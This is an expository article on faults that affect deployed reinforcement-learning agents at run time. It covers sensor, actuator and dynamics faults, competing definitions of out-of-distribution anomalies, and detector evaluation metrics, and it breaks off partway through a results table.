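# Faults and Disturbances That Strike Reinforcement-Learning Agents at Run Time

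## The agent's control loop and the points where it can fail

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to its next action. Applications include games, robotics and nuclear fusion.

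Engineers often freeze the policy when training ends and then deploy it. The agent then depends on its running conditions matching those of its training, and they can stop matching at any moment. A sensor can ice over, a motor can jam, a memory error can corrupt a calculation, or the ground can turn slippery. The frozen policy keeps producing actions anyway. Those actions move the machine, which changes what the sensors pick up next, so one broken part can affect the rest of the run.

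### Once round the loop

Gymnasium, a software library of standard test environments for reinforcement learning, includes a task called *Lunar Lander* that is small enough to serve as a running example. A simulated spacecraft starts at the top of the screen with a random push and has to settle on a landing pad at coordinates (0, 0). At every time step the agent observes eight numbers: the horizontal and vertical position, the horizontal and vertical velocity, the tilt angle, the rate at which the tilt is changing, and a flag for each of the two legs that shows whether it is touching the ground. The agent can do nothing or fire the left, main or right engine. The reward rises as the craft gets closer to the pad and slows down, and falls with tilt and engine use. A safe landing adds 100 points, a crash subtracts 100, and a run that scores at least 200 counts as solved.

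In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) trained a policy on this task, and it averaged about 230 points over 30 runs. They then kept the policy fixed and injected faults, some into the recorded observations and some into the running simulation.

The lander's state is its true position, speed and tilt at a given moment. Sensors turn the state into an observation. The policy maps the observation to a commanded action, such as "fire the main engine". An actuator, here the engine, turns the command into an executed action. Gravity and thrust then produce the next state, and the loop repeats, up to 500 times per run in Mittag and colleagues' set-up.

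On a real machine, observations commonly differ from the true state, and executed actions from the commands. *Agents and Environments*, a textbook chapter on artint.info, points out that sensors can be noisy, unreliable or broken, and that actuators are typically noisy and often slow. A robot told to travel east at one metre per second may go only approximately east at approximately that speed. These distinctions can seem unnecessary in the simulator because, when nothing is broken, it gives accurate readings and fires whichever engine the policy commanded.

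Each of these hand-overs is a place where a fault can enter. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, a collection of more than sixty test tasks, model the entry points as "disruptors" placed on the loop:

- An observation disruptor replaces the true state sₜ with a distorted version s̃ₜ = Dₛ(sₜ), and the policy works from the distorted version. The lander's height reading might come out two units too high.
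- An action disruptor replaces the commanded action aₜ with ãₜ = Dₐ(aₜ), and the machine carries out ãₜ. The main engine might fail to light.
- An environment disruptor changes the rules by which the next state follows from the present one. Gravity might be stronger than in training, or a wind might get up.

Gu and colleagues also let the observation disruptor alter the reward. This matters while an agent is still learning, but a frozen policy that takes only observations as input will behave the same whatever the reward.

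An error in the computer that evaluates the policy can also corrupt the command, even when every sensor and engine works. Gu and colleagues have no separate disruptor for such an error, which would presumably count as an altered action in their scheme.

The loop makes the consequences of a fault hard to trace. Suppose the height reading jumps two units too high at step 166. The policy now outputs actions that suit a higher lander, which may mean braking too late. The craft then picks up speed it would not otherwise have had, and the working velocity sensors measure that speed correctly. A few steps later, the observations are odd both because the height reading is wrong and because the lander really is somewhere it should not be.

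### The loop in symbols

The standard mathematical description of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function, a distribution d₀ over starting states, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ that sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. The transition function, or dynamics, matters most for faults. It is written P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) and gives the probability of each possible next state when the agent takes action aₜ in state sₜ. "Markov" means that, given the present state and action, earlier history does not change these probabilities.

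An MDP assumes that the agent has access to the state itself. Where it does not, the right description is a partially observed MDP, which adds a set of possible observations and an emission function E(oₜ | sₜ), the probability of observing oₜ when the true state is sₜ. For a policy π that uses only the current observation, the probability of a whole run τ is then a product:

p(τ) = d₀(s₀) · ∏ₜ E(oₜ | sₜ) · π(aₜ | oₜ) · P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

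Each factor corresponds to part of the machine or its surroundings. A sensor fault changes E, an error in the computer changes the effective policy π, and a change in how the world responds changes P. If the change begins at step t\*, the factors before t\* stay the same, but the probabilities of all later states, observations and actions can shift, including the outputs of parts that still work perfectly.

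An actuator fault occurs between π and P and has no factor of its own. The policy outputs aₜ, but the environment responds to ãₜ. In reinforcement-learning theory, the agent is usually just the policy, and motors and sensing hardware are part of the environment. By that definition, a jammed engine is a change in P, but someone repairing the lander will want to distinguish it from other changes in P. Mittag and colleagues log the commanded and executed actions separately when they simulate a stuck engine.

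Faults can also remove the Markov property the policy relies on. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, note that a disturbance to the observations can turn an MDP into a partially observed one. If the lander's horizontal velocity reading sticks at zero, a craft hovering over the pad and one flying quickly over it can produce the same eight numbers, and a policy that sees only the current observation must treat them alike. A policy that also sees earlier observations could in principle recover the speed from successive positions.

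### Offline distribution shift and its two senses

Most research on unfamiliar inputs comes from a simpler setting without a control loop. A model, typically an image classifier, learns from one fixed dataset and is then tested on another with a different distribution. Each example consists of an input x and a label y, and the question is which part of their joint distribution has changed.

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between inputs and labels unchanged. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes it as a change in p(x) while p(y | x) stays constant, and gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. Pedestrians look darker in the night images, but their correct label is the same.

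Semantic shift concerns the labels. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie. None of the labels it has learned is correct, so it should reject the picture. Usage of the term is not quite settled. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reserves it for the appearance of new classes, while Hodge and colleagues also include cases where the meaning of a label changes, so that p(y | x) changes while p(x) stays the same.

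Hodge and colleagues list hardware faults such as blurred cameras and vibrating sensor mounts among the causes of covariate shift, along with a software module that works in Celsius where the rest of the system works in Fahrenheit. The offline setting leaves out the effect of an error on later inputs. A policy that picks the wrong engine at one step changes what it will observe at the next, whereas a classifier that mislabels one picture in a fixed test set has no effect on the next picture. Mittag and colleagues give this as the reason why tests built for image classifiers cannot be applied unchanged to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also has no labels, as Hodge and colleagues point out, so covariate and semantic shift apply to it only by analogy, and researchers have drawn the analogy in more than one way.

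Reinforcement learning also uses the term "distributional shift" in a different sense. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent never interacts with the environment during training. It learns from a log that another policy produced, such as the treatment records of human doctors. Levine and colleagues call that other policy the behaviour policy. The new policy is trained to choose differently, so it will reach states that the log covers thinly or not at all. This shift comes from the change of policy, with no fault and no change in the transition function.

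A result from imitation learning shows how mistakes can accumulate when a policy is trained on logged data. Suppose every state in the log is labelled with the correct action, and the trained policy picks the wrong action with probability ε on states like those in the log. Over a run of H steps, the best possible guarantee on the expected number of mistakes grows as H²ε. If the training data come from states that the new policy visits, the guarantee improves to Hε. With H = 500 and ε = 0.001, the bounds are 250 mistakes and half a mistake, ignoring constants. They differ because one mistake can carry the agent into unfamiliar states, where the error rate of 0.001 no longer holds and further mistakes follow.

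With a run-time fault, the reverse happens, and the policy stays the same while the sensors, the actuators or the world change. But errors snowball in both cases, which is one reason to want an early alarm.

### How to judge a detector

A run-time fault detector takes the record of a run and assigns each time step an anomaly score, with higher scores meaning stronger evidence of an abnormality. Mittag and colleagues fit their detectors on thirty fault-free runs and then score runs in which a fault begins at a known step. Turning scores into alarms requires a threshold. Most detectors in their benchmark set it at a high percentile of the scores from fault-free data, and one sets it at the highest score from fault-free data held out for this purpose.

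An invented example illustrates the usual measures. A lander flies normally for five steps, and the detector returns the scores 1, 3, 2, 8 and 6. Then a sensor fails, and the next five scores are 4, 5, 7, 9 and 10.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. There are 25 such pairs here. The abnormal scores 4 and 5 each exceed three of the normal scores, 7 exceeds four, and 9 and 10 each exceed all five, so the abnormal score is higher in 20 of the 25 pairs and the AUROC is 0.80. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors, and *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) found no work in its field that omitted it. For the same reason, it cannot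 show how a detector will behave once a threshold is fixed. It also depends on which normal steps are used for comparison, because scores can rise gradually over a healthy run.

The false-positive rate at 95% detection better reflects practical use. It is the share of normal steps that set off the alarm when the threshold is just low enough to catch at least 95% of the abnormal steps. With only five abnormal steps, the detector must catch all five, so the alarm has to sound at any score of 4 or more. Two of the five normal steps, with scores of 8 and 6, also set it off, so the rate is 40%. Lower is better, and a detector with no information scores about 95%. Even a low rate can cause trouble in a control loop. If 1% of normal steps set off the alarm, a healthy run of 500 steps will contain five false alarms on average.

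Papers differ in which class they treat as positive, which matters when comparing their results. Mittag and colleagues treat abnormal steps as positive. In image research, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats normal examples as positive, and so do Yang and colleagues. AUROC is the same under both conventions, provided the direction of the score is also reversed, but the 95% measure is not. Under the image convention, the threshold must let at least 95% of normal steps pass as normal, so in this example the alarm sounds only above 8. The "false positives" are then the abnormal steps that the alarm misses, those scoring 4, 5 and 7, or 60% of all abnormal steps.

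Detection delay, unlike the previous two numbers, measures when the alarm sounds. It is the number of steps from the onset of the fault to the first score over the threshold. If the alarm is set to sound above 8, the score of 9 triggers it three steps after onset. If it is set to sound at 4 or more, the delay is zero, but the alarm also sounds twice before the fault begins. When the detector never fires during a run, Mittag and colleagues record the delay as if the alarm had sounded at the end. Their faults begin at step 166 of 500, so a miss counts as a delay of 334 steps, and an average close to 334 means that the detector hardly ever fired.

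## What counts as a run-time anomaly

Computing these measures requires labeling each step of a run as normal or abnormal, and researchers disagree about which steps are abnormal. In the broadest sense, a run-time anomaly is a departure from training conditions that begins or acts while the agent is running. But "training conditions" could mean the states the agent visited, the physics of its surroundings, the health of its parts or the results it achieved. A car with weak brakes may depart from only some of these.

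The terminology is not settled either. Mittag and colleagues use "out-of-distribution (OOD) detection" to mean identifying states, transitions, observations, rewards or trajectories that diverge from the agent's training distribution. They use "anomaly detection" more broadly, for detecting any event, fault or perturbation that may compromise the agent's behaviour. As Nasvytis and colleagues point out, other researchers distinguish the two terms differently or use them interchangeably, so a paper's definition matters more than the term it uses.

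### Unfamiliar states

Under the simplest definition, an anomaly is a state or observation unlike those seen in training. *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses this definition and identifies anomalies by each observation's distance from normal data.

How unlike must it be? Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, start from the strictest answer, which is that every state, transition or run the agent did not meet in training is unknown. This appeals to safety engineers, because they already know how the agent behaves everywhere else. It also rules out any generalisation, and with continuous sensor readings almost every state would be new. The usual remedy is to accept states that are similar to familiar ones, for example by measuring similarity as negative distance:

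sim(s, s′) = −‖s − s′‖

The same idea extends to whole trajectories by adding up the distances at each step, but the total can mislead. A path with the usual shape, shifted to one side, may score as less similar to the training paths than a path with a quite different shape that stays close to them.

A state can be unfamiliar to an agent even though nothing has broken. Haider and colleagues list three causes: the environment changed after training, the agent explored too little of it, or the agent failed to learn from what it did explore. Developers could in principle find gaps in exploration and learning before deployment, but it is much harder to test for a change in the environment that nobody has thought of.

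### Changes to the dynamics or the observations

An earlier paper from the same group, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023), defines an anomaly by a change in the environment, whether or not the current state is familiar. The definition starts with the Markov decision process M of the training task and applies a perturbation Γ to it. Samples from M are in-distribution, while samples from Γ(M) are out-of-distribution if the perturbation is "semantic", meaning that it shifts the transition function. Stronger gravity and an engine that delivers half the commanded thrust both qualify, because the environment then responds differently to the same command.

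Sensor noise does not count as a run-time anomaly. It makes the state harder to observe but does not change the underlying dynamics, and Haider and colleagues believe classical methods for noisy sensors already handle it.

They focus on two extremes of size:

- In the minor case, Γ(M) ≈ M. The policy should perform as if nothing had happened, and nobody should expect an alarm.
- In the severe case, Γ(M) ≠ M. The policy should suffer, and the detector should raise an alarm.

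In the experiments, a minor disturbance changed a quantity such as body mass or the size of the commanded action by 1%, and a severe one changed it by up to 100%.

A large change does not always reduce the reward by much. In CartPole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it, the severe disturbances reduced the policy's reward by only about 2%. Haider and colleagues still labelled those steps out-of-distribution (OOD). They accept that a drastic change could in theory leave the reward untouched, and they set such hidden cases aside.

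Nasvytis and colleagues object that this definition has no term for anomalies in the agent's observations, which many earlier papers had studied. Their scheme includes both sensory anomalies, which change the observations but not the environment's dynamics, and semantic anomalies, which change the transition function P(s′ | s, a). They call detecting either kind "generalised OOD detection". In their example, a self-driving car is caught in a hailstorm. Ice distorts the camera images and makes the road slippery, so both kinds of anomaly begin at once. The 2023 definition would count only the slippery road.

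"Semantic" here has its reinforcement-learning sense, which Hodge and colleagues adopt in their review and illustrate with a change in the friction of a car's tyres. For image classifiers, the word refers to new classes of object.

In the test environments that Nasvytis and colleagues built, noise is sensory if they add it to the observation after the simulator has worked out the next state, and semantic if they add the same noise to the state before the simulator does so. Someone who sees only the recorded observations may struggle to tell which has happened. When a lander's height reading jumps by two units, the sensor may have failed, or something may have thrown the lander upwards. Haider and colleagues found that their detector, designed for changes in dynamics, also responded to several kinds of sensor noise.

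*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an OOD condition most broadly, as any component of the agent–environment loop diverging from the training set-up. However, as *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, the label "OOD" does not by itself identify what changed, which could be the starting states, the observations, the transitions, the reward or several of these. For example, a lander that begins its descent upside down could be OOD even if all its parts work and gravity is normal.

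### An unfamiliar hidden context

Often the thing that changes is one the agent cannot observe directly, such as the grip of the road. Müller, Illium and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, build their definition on a model of such hidden conditions, the block contextual Markov decision process, or BC-MDP. It is a tuple (C, S, A, M), where C is the set of possible contexts, S the states and A the actions. M is now a function that gives the rules in force in each context c:

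M(c) = {Tᶜ, Sᶜ}

Tᶜ is the transition function in context c, and Sᶜ is the set of observations the agent can receive in it. A dry road and an icy one are contexts with different transition functions, because the same pressure on the brake leads to different next states. Day and night can have different observation sets, because they differ in what a camera can pick up.

Every context is either normal or anomalous, and none is both:

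C_normal ∩ C_anomalous = ∅ and C_anomalous = C \ C_normal

The task is then to find a density p that ranks every normal context above every anomalous one:

p(c) > p(c′) for all c in C_normal and all c′ in C_anomalous

An anomaly occurs when the agent acts in an unfamiliar context. Designers have data from only some of the normal contexts, and they never observe the context c itself. They have to infer it from the states and transitions it produces, which is possible only if these differ from one context to another.

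Müller and colleagues chose the model because it lets the context change in the middle of a run, since a safety monitor may have only a few time steps to react. The original contextual model, from Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor's *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (2015), keeps the context fixed. They had in mind a website whose visitors differ in age, location and device, none of which change during a visit, so their model does not cover brakes that fail halfway through a journey. *Block Contextual MDPs for Continual Learning* (2021) lets the context change but assumes that it changes smoothly, which suits gradual wear better than a snapped cable. The formula that Müller and colleagues use has no smoothness condition, so it covers both gradual and sudden changes.

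The formula cannot determine which contexts are normal. Müller and colleagues leave this to knowledge of the application, and mention the practice of writing an operational design domain, a specification of the conditions in which a system must work safely. The designers of a car meant for all weather would count rain as normal even if all their training data came from dry days. A detector fitted to those data would presumably raise an alarm the first time it rained, which would be a false alarm by the designers' definition.

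### Improbable transitions

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) also defines anomalies, but one step at a time. A transition is OOD if its probability in deployment differs from its probability in training. This definition is meant to cover both "environment-based" OOD, where the transition function has changed, and "state-based" OOD, where the agent has reached a state in which it had too little experience or the outcome is so random that experience does not help.

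Write T_train for the transition function as the agent experienced it in training, T_run for the one in force now, and π for the policy. A direct comparison of the two gives the condition

P( T_train(s₂ | s₁, π(s₁)) ≠ T_run(s₂ | s₁, π(s₁)) ) > δ

where δ sets how much deviation to tolerate. Prashant and colleagues consider this insufficient because it passes over randomness that was there all along. Suppose that, in training and afterwards, a gust is equally likely to push the lander left or right. The two transition functions match, yet nobody can predict the next state. They therefore replace the condition with one that compares the actual next state s₂ with the average outcome in training:

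P( E_train[s | s₁, π(s₁)] ≠ s₂ ) > δ

Taken literally, this condition is too broad. The average of left and right is the middle, where the lander never ends up, so every such gust would be OOD. Any continuous random noise has the same effect, because an outcome almost never equals its average exactly. A working detector must measure how far the outcome is from what training would suggest, and theirs does. Even so, the revised condition doesn't separate a change in the world from unpredictability that was always present here, a distinction an operator would want.

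Prashant and colleagues also compare their definition with one based on value uncertainty, which treats a state as OOD when estimates of its future reward vary widely. The two definitions can disagree when an ordinary transition leads towards a region the agent hardly knows, because the value is then uncertain although nothing odd has happened yet. They can also disagree after the environment changes, because a value estimate learned before the change may still be confident. In both cases Prashant and colleagues classify the transition by its probability. They defend this choice by argument, without an independent standard, so the comparison explains their definition but doesn't really test it.

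### Actions with abnormal effects

Natan, Stern and Kalech (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems*, also compare outcomes with those of training, but they attribute an abnormal outcome to the action. They consider an agent to be operating normally if the outcomes of its actions are about as probable as they were in similar states during training, and abnormally if some of its actions have unexpected effects. Their purpose is diagnosis, and their formal version begins by measuring how consistent a run is with the policy and a simulator of the healthy system.

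A part can break well before any action has an abnormal effect. Natan, Stern and Kalech (2024), in *Diagnosing Non-Intermittent Anomalies in Reinforcement Learning Policy Executions*, give an example from MountainCar, a task in which a car in a valley has to build up enough speed to climb the hill on its right. The car can accelerate left, accelerate right or do nothing. Suppose that accelerating left has no effect from the start. The policy begins with three accelerations to the right and two steps of doing nothing, so the car moves exactly as a working one would. The fault first affects the car at step 6, when the policy first commands it to accelerate left.

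*OIL-AD* (2024) applies the label "anomaly" to a whole sequence of decisions. The cause may be unexpected transitions or an "anomalous intention", which means that the agent acts as if it were pursuing a different reward. Because a frozen policy does not change, the second cause could arise at run time only if someone replaced the policy or an error corrupted it.

### A loss of reward or safety

Many operators will care more about whether a change does harm than about what has changed. The 2024 paper by Haider and colleagues describes a similarity measure based on this idea, which treats two states as alike if the agent can expect similar future reward from them. For safety, the equivalent is a list of events that must not happen. In the paper's experiments with a robot arm that moves a box, the critical events were dropping the box on the floor and dropping it onto the table from more than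 ten centimetres.

A deployed agent often receives no reward signal, because computing one may require human supervision or expensive monitoring equipment. Müller and colleagues therefore exclude reward-based detection, though they grant that comparing rewards statistically works well when rewards are available and only performance matters. An unknown situation need not lead to a harmful decision, as Haider and colleagues stress, and a policy can also fail in familiar conditions.

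### Six hard cases

The differences are easiest to see when all the definitions face the same cases:

- **Smudged lens.** Dirt on a camera puts the same error into every picture.
- **Rare state.** A healthy lander gets the hardest starting push that the simulator allows, one that never came up in training, and reaches a speed that is new to it.
- **Weak brakes.** A car's brakes lose some of their power. The policy brakes for longer, stays within familiar speeds and distances, and loses no reward.
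- **Roadside fire.** A forest burns beside the highway without affecting the drive.
- **Late readings.** Every sensor value is correct, but it arrives ten steps late.
- **Tampering.** Someone falsifies a speed reading so that it resembles ordinary sensor drift.

The verdicts in the table follow from the wording of each definition. "If worse" means the case counts only if the agent performs worse or becomes less safe.

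| Definition | Smudged lens | Rare state | Weak brakes | Roadside fire | Late readings | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar state | If the picture looks unusual | Yes | No | If a sensor picks it up | No | Once the value looks unusual |
| Changed transition function | No | No | Unclear | Unclear | No | No |
| Sensory or semantic anomaly | Sensory | No | Semantic | Sensory | Sensory | Sensory |
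| Unfamiliar hidden context | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Improbable transition | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the state includes the scenery | If readings and actions stop matching | If the value changes implausibly |
| Action with abnormal effect | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Loss of reward or safety | If worse | If worse | No | No | If worse | If worse |

The smudged lens exposes a weakness in the action-based definition. Every action still has its normal effect, so by that definition nothing is wrong. But a consistency check relies on observations, which the smudge distorts. Natan and colleagues take a consistency of zero to mean that at least one action has failed, so a smudge that produced a zero would lead a mechanic to inspect the motors instead of cleaning the lens.

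Definitions based on a change in the environment exclude rare states, because the environment has not changed. These states are no safer for the policy, which lacks practice in them. Prashant and colleagues deliberately include them, counting high speeds in *Lunar Lander* as OOD because their trained policy rarely reaches those speeds.

The two halves of the 2023 definition by Haider and colleagues conflict in the case of the weak brakes. The transition function has changed, which makes the case OOD, but the policy's performance does not drop, which is what they expect of a minor perturbation. Müller and colleagues list reduced braking power among the situations a monitor may have to handle. Reporting it is useful in practice because a policy that copes on a flat road may not cope on a steep hill.

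Müller and colleagues also give the example of a forest fire. A car whose only goal is to get from one place to another might ignore the smoke, whereas a monitor could alert the operator. The scheme of Nasvytis and colleagues would class the fire as sensory because it changes the camera images but not how the car handles, even though the camera is working perfectly. The fire would be semantic if "the state" meant the whole scene and not just the car and the road. Haider and colleagues count new semantic concepts as changes to the transition function, which would include the fire, but the fire still does not harm the policy's performance. Training a policy to ignore irrelevant scenery could make such anomalies harder to detect, though Müller and colleagues leave open whether it does.

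A definition that considers one observation at a time cannot identify late readings as anomalies. Mittag and colleagues point this out about their own delay test, in which each delayed reading is an ordinary state. The anomaly is in how the readings relate to the actions. When the lander fires its engine, the recorded speed does not respond for several steps. There is no obvious way to represent this in a BC-MDP, because a delay changes neither the physics nor the set of possible observations. One could treat the delay as part of the context, but then the transition function would have to describe readings instead of true states.

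Almost all of the definitions classify tampering the same way as the innocent fault it imitates, because they don't consider an intruder's purpose. The "anomalous intention" in *OIL-AD* is the agent's. Müller and colleagues think it unrealistic to assume that an adversary can alter observations directly, though they suggest that another learning agent could one day cause anomalies. Distinguishing tampering from a fault matters because an attacker, unlike a worn sensor, might adapt to the monitor. Evidence of intent would probably have to come from outside the control loop, for instance from access records.

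### Choosing a definition

No definition is best in all six cases, and the right choice depends on what the alarm is for. If the alarm is meant to show whether to trust the policy right now, it makes sense to define anomalies as unfamiliar states, because they fall outside what the policy has experienced. However, this definition will also trigger alarms over harmless novelties, and it will miss any fault that the policy compensates for.

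The sensory and semantic categories are more useful for planning tests because they help testers remember to cover both halves of the agent-environment loop. However, they don't show how serious an anomaly is, and they omit rare states. The narrower 2023 definition suits research on changed dynamics but would be a poor specification for a whole machine because it excludes all sensor faults. The definition based on actions is the useful one for repairs, provided that the observations are reliable.

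Defining anomalies as hidden contexts suits machines that run for long periods in changing surroundings, and this definition can cover nearly everything in the table. It is flexible because it leaves the hardest decision, which contexts are normal, to the designer. Defining anomalies as improbable transitions makes a detector easiest to build, because each step can be judged separately from recorded data. However, every step of a slow or persistent disturbance may look plausible, and Nasvytis and colleagues warn that detectors that judge one transition at a time risk missing such disturbances.

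Loss of reward or safety is the natural standard for judging whether an alarm was worth having, but it tends to come too late to trigger one, because the failure, such as a dropped box, has already happened.

The choice of definition also affects detectors' scores. In one of the tests by Mittag and colleagues, the fault exaggerates the lander's movement only on steps when the policy commands the main engine, yet they label every step after onset as abnormal. This labelling fits the idea of a changed context, because the machine is faulty throughout. By the transition-based definition, only the altered steps are abnormal. Suppose the policy commands the main engine on a quarter of the steps after onset, and a detector scores all of those above every normal step but cannot tell the remaining three quarters from normal. If every step after onset is labelled abnormal, the detector's AUROC is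 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5, or about 0.63. If only the altered steps are labelled abnormal, its AUROC is 1.

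## Sensor faults and late or corrupted observations

A faulty sensor changes what the policy observes (the emission function E) but not the rules of the world (the transition function P). Let sₜ be the true value of one quantity, such as the lander's height, and oₜ the reading the policy receives. With a healthy sensor, oₜ = sₜ. The table shows how each common fault changes this equation, where t\* is when the fault begins and b, c, d and k are constants.

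| Fault | Reading after onset | Possible physical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | oₜ = sₜ + εₜ, with a fresh random εₜ at each step | Electrical interference |
| Constant bias | oₜ = sₜ + b | A sensor knocked out of position |
| Wrong scale | oₜ = c · sₜ | A gauge calibrated for another range |
| Slow drift | oₜ = sₜ + d · (t − t\*) | A sensor that is warming up or ageing |
| Dropout to zero | oₜ = 0 | A cut cable or a lost data link |
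| Crossed channels | Channel 1 shows quantity 2, and channel 2 shows quantity 1 | Swapped wires or a software defect |
| Delay | oₜ = sₜ₋ₖ | A congested link or slow image processing |

Real faults often combine these types. The confusion between Celsius and Fahrenheit mentioned earlier causes both a scale error and a bias, because F = 1.8C + 32. Dropout can also be intermittent. Mittag and colleagues set each reading to zero independently at every step, with a probability of up to 0.8. Missing data can also show up as values other than zero. *Robust Reinforcement Learning-Based Locomotion for Resource-Constrained Quadrupeds with Exteroceptive Sensing* (2025) fills gaps in its walking robot's terrain map with default heights, so a blind spot could look like ordinary ground.

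How abnormal a false reading looks depends on the channel. A false tilt reading of zero looks normal because it means the lander is upright. The leg-contact flags are zero for most of the flight, so a dead leg sensor makes no difference until touchdown. If the horizontal and vertical speeds are swapped, each number may still be plausible, and the fault shows only when someone compares the speeds with the changes in position.

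### How a false reading changes the true path

In an invented example, a policy that acts on such readings has to keep a cart at position 0. At each step it reads the position and moves the cart back by 0.8 times the reading. With a working sensor, the cart's distance from 0 shrinks to a fifth of its size at every step.

If the sensor develops a bias of +2 while the cart is at 0, the policy receives a reading of 2 and moves the cart to −1.6. The next readings are 0.4, 0.08 and 0.016, and the cart settles at −2. It stays in the wrong position for the rest of the run, but the readings look abnormal for only two or three steps.

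Drift is worse. If the false part of the reading grows by 0.01 per step, the reading levels off at 0.0125 while the cart moves away from where it should be at 0.01 per step. After 500 steps it is about five units off. A scale factor of 3 makes the policy overcorrect, so each error is −1.4 times the last and the cart swings ever more widely. If the reading drops out to zero, the policy stops correcting errors. In all these cases the cart still moves exactly as commanded, so its dynamics are intact.

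A trained policy is more complicated than a multiplication by 0.8, but the same thing should happen to some degree whenever a policy steers a false reading towards a target. The loop then hides the fault from anyone who looks only at that reading, though an independent second sensor would expose it.

Mittag and colleagues add their sensor faults to the recorded observations after the run ends, so the policy never acts on them. In the cart example, a bias added to the recording would shift every later reading by 2, whereas a bias in the live loop almost disappears from the record within three steps. Tests on edited recordings may therefore make some sensor faults look easier to catch than they are.

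### Sensor faults against dynamics faults

An early benchmark, Danesh and Fern's *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021), did let the policy act on the false readings. Danesh and Fern trained a policy for each of seven simulated tasks, including Lunar Lander, CartPole and several walking robots, and switched on an anomaly at a random moment in the run. Four of their anomalies affected the sensors: noise, wrong scale, drift and shutdown to zero. The other four affected what they called the dynamics: wind from the left, wind from the right, altered gravity, and altered body parts or engine power.

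Later descriptions of the benchmark sometimes mention only one of its two groups. Nasvytis and colleagues' survey of related work describes it as types of "observational noise", although their appendix correctly lists both groups. Danesh and Fern also class wind under "dynamics", but in the simpler tasks they simulated it by cancelling a share of the left or right commands and reinforcing the opposite ones, which is closer to an actuator fault by the definitions used here.

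The dynamics anomalies usually reduced reward more than the sensor anomalies did. The lander averaged 213.5 points without anomalies, between 124 and 186 with sensor anomalies, and between 81 and 118 with dynamics anomalies. In six of the seven tasks, every dynamics anomaly reduced reward more than every sensor anomaly. The exception was HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, where the two ranges overlapped.

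Danesh and Fern chose the sizes of their anomalies in pilot tests so that the policy would not crash soon after onset, and they aimed to corrupt at most a fifth of the sensor channels. Different sizes could have reversed the order, so the results do not show that broken sensors are generally the milder problem. A lander with no working sensors would presumably do worse than one in slightly stronger gravity.

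Dynamics anomalies did more damage than sensor anomalies and were also harder to detect. Danesh and Fern tried four detectors that predict upcoming observations and score the prediction error. The best used a recurrent network called RIQN. Averaged over the four detectors, the AUROC was 0.92 to 0.96 for sensor anomalies, depending on the task, and 0.77 to 0.83 for dynamics anomalies.

Drift was the hardest sensor fault to detect with one-step-ahead predictions, because it adds almost no error between consecutive readings. Predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead made drift easier to detect but made sensor shutdown harder to detect, since a sudden fault is clearest in the next reading.

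The alarms were less impressive. They sounded about five or six steps after a sensor anomaly began, but also on roughly 9% to 18% of normal steps. Random alarms at a rate of 10% would sound once every ten steps on average.

### Errors that persist from one step to the next

Many real sensor errors fall between independent noise, whose value at each step is unrelated to the last, and constant bias, which never changes. Nasvytis and colleagues give the example of dust on a camera lens, which produces a run of similar errors.

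They model this with an autoregressive process, in which the error Yₜ depends on its own past values:

Yₜ = μ + φ₁Yₜ₋₁ + φ₂Yₜ₋₂ + … + φₚYₜ₋ₚ + εₜ

Here εₜ is a new random shock, and each φ sets how strongly an earlier error carries over. If μ is zero and only φ₁ is non-zero, each error is φ₁ times the last one plus a shock. When φ₁ is also zero, the errors are independent noise. At 0.95, the value in their illustrations, an error takes about 14 steps to fade to half its size, so over a few steps it looks much like a bias.

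Nasvytis and colleagues first trained each policy with independent noise, at levels that cut the achievable reward by about 1%, 25% or 50%, so noise was part of normal operation. At a random step in each test run, the noise became correlated with the noise either one or two steps earlier. Its magnitude stayed the same, so the detector had to rely on the change in correlation.

They compared four detectors. PEDM, the leading method at the time, predicts the next observation from the current one and the action. OCD and Chan's method are statistical methods that detect sudden changes in a stream of numbers, chiefly in its average. DEXTER, their own method, computes summary statistics over the last ten steps. The table gives the AUROC for one-step and then two-step correlation, at the middle noise level where there were several. The "bare series" is pure noise with no task behind it. Acrobot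 is a two-link pendulum that must swing itself upwards, and Reacher is a jointed arm that must touch a target.

| Detector | Bare series | CartPole | Acrobot | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.51 / 0.50 | 0.60 / 0.51 | 0.52 / 0.54 | 0.84 / 0.51 |
| OCD | 0.79 / 0.77 | 0.76 / 0.72 | 0.75 / 0.76 | 0.51 / 0.51 |
| Chan | 0.64 / 0.64 | 0.72 / 0.75 | 0.76 / 0.71 | 0.52 / 0.52 |
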